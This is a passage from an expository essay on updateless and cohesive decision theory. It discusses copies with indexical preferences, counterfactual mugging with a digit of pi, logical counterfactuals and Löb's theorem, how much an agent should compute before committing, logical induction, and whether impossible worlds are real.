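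An agent that expects this game, with an even chance of each role, averages 3.5 by cooperating in both roles and −0.5 by defecting in both. It would therefore rather not be using that formula when the game begins. Even if some earlier computation determines both outputs and so links them, intervening on one output cuts the arrows leading into it, so the link is lost unless the agent intervenes on the earlier computation itself.

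The argument is correct about the published formula, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned the fix. They explain in two footnotes that the agent chooses a policy in their preferred version, and that they left this out for simplicity because it matters only in some multi-agent dilemmas. After a reader pointed this out, the post's author agreed that the preferred version seems to solve the problem.

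The guard and inmate game also shows a weakness in the rescue of UDT1. If the intuition correctly predicts what happens when someone alters only the guard's output, it has to hold the inmate's output fixed, so UDT1 defects. If the intuition assumes that the two outputs always match, UDT1 cooperates here but fails in the coordination game. UDT1.1 succeeds in both games without either assumption.

Even if a theory endorses itself, users of other theories may still have no reason to switch to it. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, who are randomly paired for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and can't tell which type they are facing. With the earlier payoffs and 10% causal agents, the updateless agents cooperate and average $900,000, while the causal agents defect and average $901,000. A causal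 agent that became updateless would lose $1,000. One reader thought this no more serious than the familiar advantage of being able to cheat undetected. Dai considers the implications an open question, but the case makes it harder to present UDT as an improvement that every agent has reason to adopt.

### Caring about the self one turns out to be

In the guard-inmate game, the best policy leaves both copies better off than mutual defection. In other games, the copies' interests conflict. Suppose Omega makes two copies, asks copy 1 for $100, and gives copy 2 $10,000 if copy 1 pays. An updateless agent that values both copies' money equally pays, because the total rises by $9,900. A person who woke up as copy 1 might object that she doesn't care how much money copy 2 gets.

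As in the bomb case, UDT can't represent her attitude, because its utility function doesn't mark either copy as "me". The designer can make a dollar for copy 1 count more than a dollar for copy 2. If it counts 50 times as much, copy 1 still pays, and if it counts 200 times as much, copy 1 refuses. But the weights stay fixed whichever copy is choosing, so the two copies can't each favour themselves.

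Dai says UDT only appears to solve the problem of such indexical preferences, because it assumes the agent has none. People seem to have them, and he thinks this helps explain why they resist paying in counterfactual mugging. Once someone knows the coin landed tails, she cares about the self who would lose $100 and not about the self who would have won $10,000 on heads.

This explanation is more natural when both copies exist. Suppose Omega takes the $100 from a charity, and would have given the charity $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. Many people who refuse to pay from their own pockets would probably refuse on the charity's behalf too, although they have no selfish interest in the result. To explain their refusal, the indexical preference has to be for this world over worlds that might have been. Critics of paying would more likely say that they don't believe the heads world exists,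 so there is nobody in it to care about.

An agent with indexical preferences also has reason to change them. Before Omega makes the copies, a selfish agent with an even chance of becoming either one expects to gain $4,950 from a commitment to pay. It would therefore change itself, if it could, so that copy 1 would not favour itself. A reply below Dai's post compares this to hyperbolic discounting, in which people plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller one when it is close at hand. According to the reply, both are disagreements between versions of the same agent, which a rational agent should be able to settle by internal negotiation. The comparison works before the copying, when each future copy could benefit from the agreement. But once copy 1 knows its number, it has nothing to gain from copy 2 and so no reason to negotiate.

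Cohesive theory seems to accommodate such preferences more easily, because Meacham's utilities represent what a particular agent values at a particular time. Copy 1 and copy 2 can therefore have different utilities. Whether this lets copy 1 keep its $100 depends on what copy 1 values.

The agent may value money for whichever copy it turns out to be. The possibilities in Meacham's formula must then specify which person is the agent, and he doesn't say whether they do. The agent had the same preference before the copying, and copy 1 has learned only which copy it is. Cohesive theory ranks strategies by initial credences, under which the agent had an even chance of becoming either copy. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 under both of Meacham's formulas, so copy 1 pays even though its utilities are entirely selfish.

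Alternatively, copy 1 may have cared equally about both future copies at first and started to favour itself only after waking up. The first formula uses copy 1's initial utilities, so copy 1 still pays. The second uses its current utilities, by which paying costs $100 and gains nothing, so copy 1 refuses. In this case, cohesive theory allows an agent to favour the self it turned out to be. UDT allows this only if the new preference counts as a change to the algorithm's code.

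The second formula doesn't similarly allow an agent to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The person who meets Omega would also have existed if the coin had landed heads, and under her current utilities she still values the $10,000 she would have received. Her initial credence in heads is still one half, so she pays under both formulas. To refuse under the second, she would have to stop caring what happens to her on heads, which would make paying worth −$50. Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't normally make her stop caring about that.

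## Mathematical facts the agent has not worked out

Someone who has never calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi can be as unsure whether it is even as she is whether a tossed coin will land heads. This is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about mathematical or logical facts that computation alone could in principle settle. Under both cohesive and updateless decision theory, an agent judges a plan by credences from before the evidence came in, so applying either theory requires specifying whether those credences already assign certainty to every mathematical truth.

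### What ordinary credences rule out

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the problem as how to assign something like probabilities to statements an agent has neither proved nor disproved. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The axioms of arithmetic imply that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain that the digit is even. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the same holds for every logical fact if a reasoner's beliefs respect basic logical constraints. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces the point back at least to Good in 1950.

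Decision theorists usually accept this as an idealisation. Barnett, for example, assumes an agent with unlimited computing resources. Dai does not, so his algorithm needs a mathematical intuition.

Meacham doesn't say whether an ur-prior, which is free of evidence, is also free of mathematical knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally held that we can know mathematics without evidence from experience. If so, removing an agent's evidence leaves its mathematical knowledge intact, and its ur-prior is logically perfect and gives "the digit is even" a probability of 1. But most people who know the digit have read it in a table or on a screen, which looks like ordinary evidence. An ur-prior that excluded everything the agent had calculated or looked up would be logically imperfect, and could give even and odd a probability of one half each.

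A logically imperfect ur-prior doesn't fit Meacham's formula as it stands. The formula adds up value over possible worlds, and the digit is even in all of them. To use such an ur-prior, we would have to add impossible worlds in which the digit is odd.

### A digit of pi as the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's sequel to his original post, replaces Omega's coin with this digit. Omega says that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit.

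The table compares four agents. We again have to derive the cohesive verdicts from Meacham's formula, and we assume that the agent's strategy bears on Omega's prediction.

| Agent | Probability of "odd" when it ranks plans | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive, logically perfect ur-prior | 0 | −$100 | Refuses |
| Cohesive, logically imperfect ur-prior | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pays |
| UDT, intuition gives each parity one half | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pays |
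| UDT, computes the digit before choosing a policy | 0 | −$100 | Refuses |

Refusing is worth nothing in every row. Both theories tell the agent to pay when the outcome depends on an ordinary coin. When it depends on a mathematical fact the agent has not worked out, either theory can tell the agent to pay or to refuse, depending on how much mathematics the agent takes into account when it ranks its plans.

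A UDT agent's choice can also depend on how it learns the digit. If Omega tells it the digit, that information is part of its input, which it doesn't update on. If its own mathematical intuition works out the digit, the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes change. The same agent could therefore pay when Omega tells it the digit and refuse after checking the digit itself. In the discussion below Schmied's post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Dai confirms that the original versions of UDT update on mathematical facts.

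Under Meacham's second formula, a cohesive agent can be unsure which kind of ur-prior is right. If it has credence q in the imperfect one, paying is worth 4,950q − 100(1 − q), so it pays if q is more than about 2%.

A logically perfect ur-prior has a strange consequence even in cases without a predictor. Suppose someone who hasn't calculated the digit can take a bet that wins $10,000 if it is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Given her current credences, the bet's expected value is $4,950. But if the digit is in fact even, every strategy that accepts the bet loses $100 according to a logically perfect ur-prior, so cohesive decision theory recommends declining. She can't know that declining is the right choice without calculating the digit.

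In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev (2012) used the same bet to argue for paying Omega. He imagines an AI that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a successor that can. The successor will meet Omega, and the AI will get the winnings. Writing a successor that pays is equivalent to accepting the bet, so the AI writes one that pays. To be consistent, it should also pay when it meets Omega itself, even if by then the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this startling. The AI would need a permanent "logical prior" and would have to keep caring about worlds in which arithmetic came out differently.

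The verdict can also depend on how Omega chose the digit. Nesov suggests treating the digit's position as random. If Omega picks a position by chance and asks for money whenever the digit there is even, the agent has ordinary empirical uncertainty about the position. About half of the digits are odd, so paying is worth about $4,950 even under a logically perfect ur-prior, without any need for impossible worlds. The problem remains hard if Omega was always going to use the 10,000th digit.

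In that case, it isn't clear what Omega is supposed to predict. If Omega had used the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5, it would have had to work out what the agent would do if 5 were even. Nesov proposes that Omega find the place where the agent's program calculates whether the digit is odd, replace the result with "no", and run the altered program. But a program might calculate the parity in several places or in a disguised form. A commenter asked whether Omega could also work out what someone would do if 1 were even, and concluded that the answer would depend on the details of Omega's own code.

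The same commenter accepted that there is an objective answer if Omega predicts only what the agent would do if told that the digit is even. An agent that checks might then discover that the digit is odd. Dai suggested that checking might not be enough. If Omega tests agents by altering their code, an agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or its own code has been altered. Dai thought the agent should then act as if it didn't know the answer, and pay.

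### Options that are mathematically false

Logical uncertainty affects every choice a UDT agent makes, not only rare problems in which a digit of pi determines whether the agent is asked for money. The agent's algorithm S is a definite program, so what S returns on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent compares five possible outputs, only one of the five statements "S returns this output" is true, and the agent can make the comparison only while it doesn't know which one.

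Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent knows every logical truth, so if it knew its own source code, it would already know its act. It then couldn't condition on the other acts. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. For an act that the agent is certain it won't perform, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

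A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to choose the worse of two options and would choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. When the agent conditions on choosing the better option, it must also suppose that its hardware is damaged. The better option may then look worse, and the agent would reject it because of the supposed damage.

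Logical counterfactuals avoid the division by zero, but they require the agent to reason from a falsehood. Schwarz and Barnett had already criticised such reasoning in Newcomb's problem, and Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which it goes wrong even in a simple choice. An agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 would lead to a certain amount and taking $10 to a smaller amount. If it finds such a proof, it takes $5; otherwise it takes $10.

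If there were a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing", the agent would eventually find it and take $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent's own proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove the sentence itself. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

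The example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes $10 only by default. If it instead looks for the shortest proof about each option and takes the better option, it gets the $10. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that misleading proofs can also be short, and that they barely get longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

The agent could also occasionally try each option at random to learn what happens. That works in many cases, but a rare, unpredictable act can have different results from a habit. Their example is someone applying for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who is an excellent judge of character may not foresee a single random theft, but would never hire someone who steals habitually.

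Soares and Fallenstein discuss a version of UDT that handles some of these cases. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If someone uses this method to advise a simple program that always returns "low", it can recommend "medium". The program provably never returns "medium", so one can prove vacuously that returning "medium" leads to the best outcome. The method avoids this error when an agent uses it to choose its own policy. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't adopt a certain policy, it would adopt that policy and contradict itself, so no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent.

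This version needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. It also works only when the outcome of a policy is provable. If outcomes are only probable, the agent has to condition on its own output again, which brings back the division by zero.

A cohesive agent faces this problem only if we describe the agent in the same way. Meacham treats an agent's strategy as an ordinary contingent fact. An agent that knows all of mathematics and starts out certain that it runs a particular program gives every strategy but one a probability of zero. But an agent with no evidence doesn't know which program it runs, so even a logically perfect ur-prior can leave its strategy open. The problem is harder to avoid on the first-credence reading, since a robot might know its source code from the start. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek similarly argues that the problem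 of impossible suppositions depends on a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for humans but may hold for artificial agents.

### How much to compute before committing

An agent can choose its policy before it looks at an ordinary coin. It may not be able to do the same with a mathematical fact, because comparing policies requires calculation, and its calculations may reveal facts that it would have done better not to use.

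Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game that Slepnev devised. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The human can't simulate the AI, but she knows that it can simulate her, so she writes 9, counting on it to predict this. The AI does predict it and writes 1, so she gets $9 and it gets $1.

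Dai found a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma and described it in a 2011 message that he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Two UDT agents play the game once. Agent A can run 10^100 steps of computation, and agent B can run far more. While working out the consequences of its own choice, B is likely to simulate A and learn A's move. That move then looks fixed to B, so B defects. If A foresees this, it defects too, and both miss the reward for cooperating.

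Dai's proposed remedy, UDT2, has the agent jointly choose which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could become a program that cooperates only if both original agents become that same program within a time limit. If B then discovers this, B's best move is to become that program too, because otherwise A will defect. Dai never fully specified UDT2, and he was not very happy with it when he reposted the message.

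Martín Soto, who has written about agents that are updateless about mathematics, sees a general trade-off. An agent whose later acts depend on what it learns can respond better to the facts, but other agents may exploit that dependence. Soto argues that no rule can determine how much dependence is best regardless of the agent's beliefs. The agent has to choose a policy using its prior, before it knows which situations it will face, and agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies.

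Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent deliberately punishes it for knowing something. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn and admitted that he had partly caricatured them, but said they still have to decide in advance how their acts should depend on what they learn.

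Yudkowsky's reply works for an agent that already has its policy. If the policy is to pay Omega, the agent can safely calculate the digit and pay anyway. But the reply leaves open how much the agent should calculate before it has a policy. In the number game, the AI got only $1 because it simulated the human before it had committed to anything.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that committing early is also risky, because an agent that never updates on mathematics could follow a stupid strategy forever if it was once wrong about a calculation. Some decision theorists therefore want agents to update on everything they compute but not on what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it refuses to pay Omega once it has calculated the digit. Supporters accept that loss because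 they expect such offers to be rare. The agent would also still write 1 in the number game, which is harder to dismiss because one party in a negotiation can often predict the other.

### What logical induction offers

The best-developed account of logical uncertainty is logical induction. *Math for AI safety* describes it as a market in mathematical sentences. Each day, a logical inductor sets a price for every sentence, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. A price of 0.5 for "the 10,000th digit is even" acts as a probability of one half.

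Traditionally, a rational agent's credences must not expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Nobody with limited computing power can meet this standard for mathematics, because anyone who has calculated more could profit from the agent's ignorance. A logical inductor's prices only have to prevent traders who use reasonably fast methods from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* derives a range of properties that one would want from good mathematical reasoning from this condition alone.

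Logical induction could supply the probabilities that Dai's mathematical intuition needs. An agent could run a logical inductor for a fixed time, use its prices to choose a policy, and then follow that policy while it keeps calculating. If the policy is to pay Omega, the agent still pays after it has worked out the digit. If the agent instead faces an ordinary bet on the digit, the best policy is to calculate first and bet accordingly.

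But the agent's choices still depend on when it stops. Suppose the price of "odd" is 0.005 on day 10, when the inductor has learned very little, 0.5 on day 1,000, and 0 after a proof appears on day 100,000. Paying Omega is then worth −$49.50 by the first price, $4,950 by the second and −$100 by the third, so of these three days, the agent pays only if it stops on day 1,000. It can't just stop as early as possible, because the first prices may be poor and would produce poor policies for everything else.

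According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the agent should know little enough about mathematics to give Omega the money, but enough to understand the structure of the problem. Logical induction doesn't identify how much knowledge that is, because its guarantees mostly concern how prices behave over a long run, and the agent has to choose its policy on a particular day. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers how an inductor that receives no theorems would handle Omega's digit of pi. This case raises doubts that complete updatelessness is achievable, as opposed to the partial kind an agent gets by choosing its policy early.

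*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses several versions of UDT to study when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier research concentrated on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and it met serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid these particular obstacles, and the paper sketches some basic positive results for those that maximise expected utility.

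*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents an agent that compares whole policies. If it keeps several models of its environment, it judges each policy by the model in which that policy does worst. For Newcomb-like problems, the model can depend directly on the policy, and the agent passes both its policy and its act to the environment. The model already specifies what would happen if the agent's code returned something else, so the agent doesn't have to work this out. In UDT, the agent's mathematical intuition is supposed to work it out from the code.

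### Whether impossible worlds are real

In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied argues that disputes about updateless choice are really disputes about what exists. He considers someone who faces blackmail without having had a chance to commit to refusing. The blackmailer acts only if he predicts payment. Schmied thinks refusing makes sense only on some unusual view of reality. There might be other branches of reality in which a policy of refusing prevents the blackmail, refusing might make the present situation impossible, or the victim might be an abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world.

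Dai replied that his first post had been open about its assumptions. The post suggested that a general decision theory should by default allow for Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematical structure physically exists. The agent might also care about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically. If every possible world exists, there is an obvious reason to give the unobserved ones some weight. But Dai doesn't think this reason extends to mathematics, because it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too. For example, no structure in Tegmark's multiverse contains a pi whose 10,000th digit is odd.

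Others in the discussion denied that a decision theory needs any such claims. In a deterministic universe, even a causal theorist evaluates acts that were never going to happen, and nobody concludes that those acts are real. Schmied answered that under every theory the agent supposes false things about what it will do, but only under this kind of theory does it suppose that its present situation is impossible.

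The critics are right that one can define the theory without saying what exists, but it is much harder to give an agent a reason to pay that way. With an ordinary coin, a defender can at least point to another self who would have received the $10,000, but with the digit of pi, that self is impossible. One could treat the weights as measures of concern, as Slepnev did when he wrote of "logical degrees of caring". But a commenter on his post objected that agents care about structures, not statements describing them, and a false mathematical statement doesn't describe any structure.

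Schmied suggested avoiding impossible worlds by treating the discovery of a mathematical fact as an ordinary experience. If Omega tells Schmied that a digit is even and he checks it, he could still be mistaken. Perhaps he is only a computation that wrongly believes the digit is even, when it is actually odd and his willingness to pay earns the reward. An earlier commenter on Slepnev's post made a similar comparison. If opening a safe requires solving a mathematical problem, then not knowing the solution feels just like not knowing what is in the safe.

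A reply to that comment explained why the two kinds of ignorance might still need different treatment. An agent that opens a box usually learns which of many possible worlds it is in, since the box is full in some and empty in others, whereas an agent that calculates a digit learns what every working calculator in every world will show.

Soto's draft report *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023), which participants in the 2026 discussion brought up, raises a related difficulty. Omega can simulate, without contradiction, an agent who sees a coin land the other way. But if Omega tells a simulated agent that an odd digit is even, she may do the calculation and notice the lie. Omega would also have to falsify part of her reasoning, and there is no principled way to decide which part. Schmied was not convinced, because some part of the agent's reasoning must be calculating the parity, even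 if nobody can say exactly which.

Doubting one's own calculation gives little reason to pay. As with an ordinary coin, paying is worthwhile only if the losing side has a probability below about 99%, and an agent that has checked the digit will rarely doubt its result that much. To get an expected gain of $4,950, the agent has to use the even odds it had before it calculated anything.

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) constructs a formal prior of this kind. The procedure draws sentences at random and keeps each one unless a simple logic of provability shows that it conflicts with those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is eventually kept. The agent conditions on the fact that a theorem-prover has proved a sentence, rather than on the sentence itself, so it treats its own proofs exactly like those of another computer running the same program. Learning mathematics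 then works much like learning from any other experience, but the prior still has to give weight to worlds in which the digit is odd.
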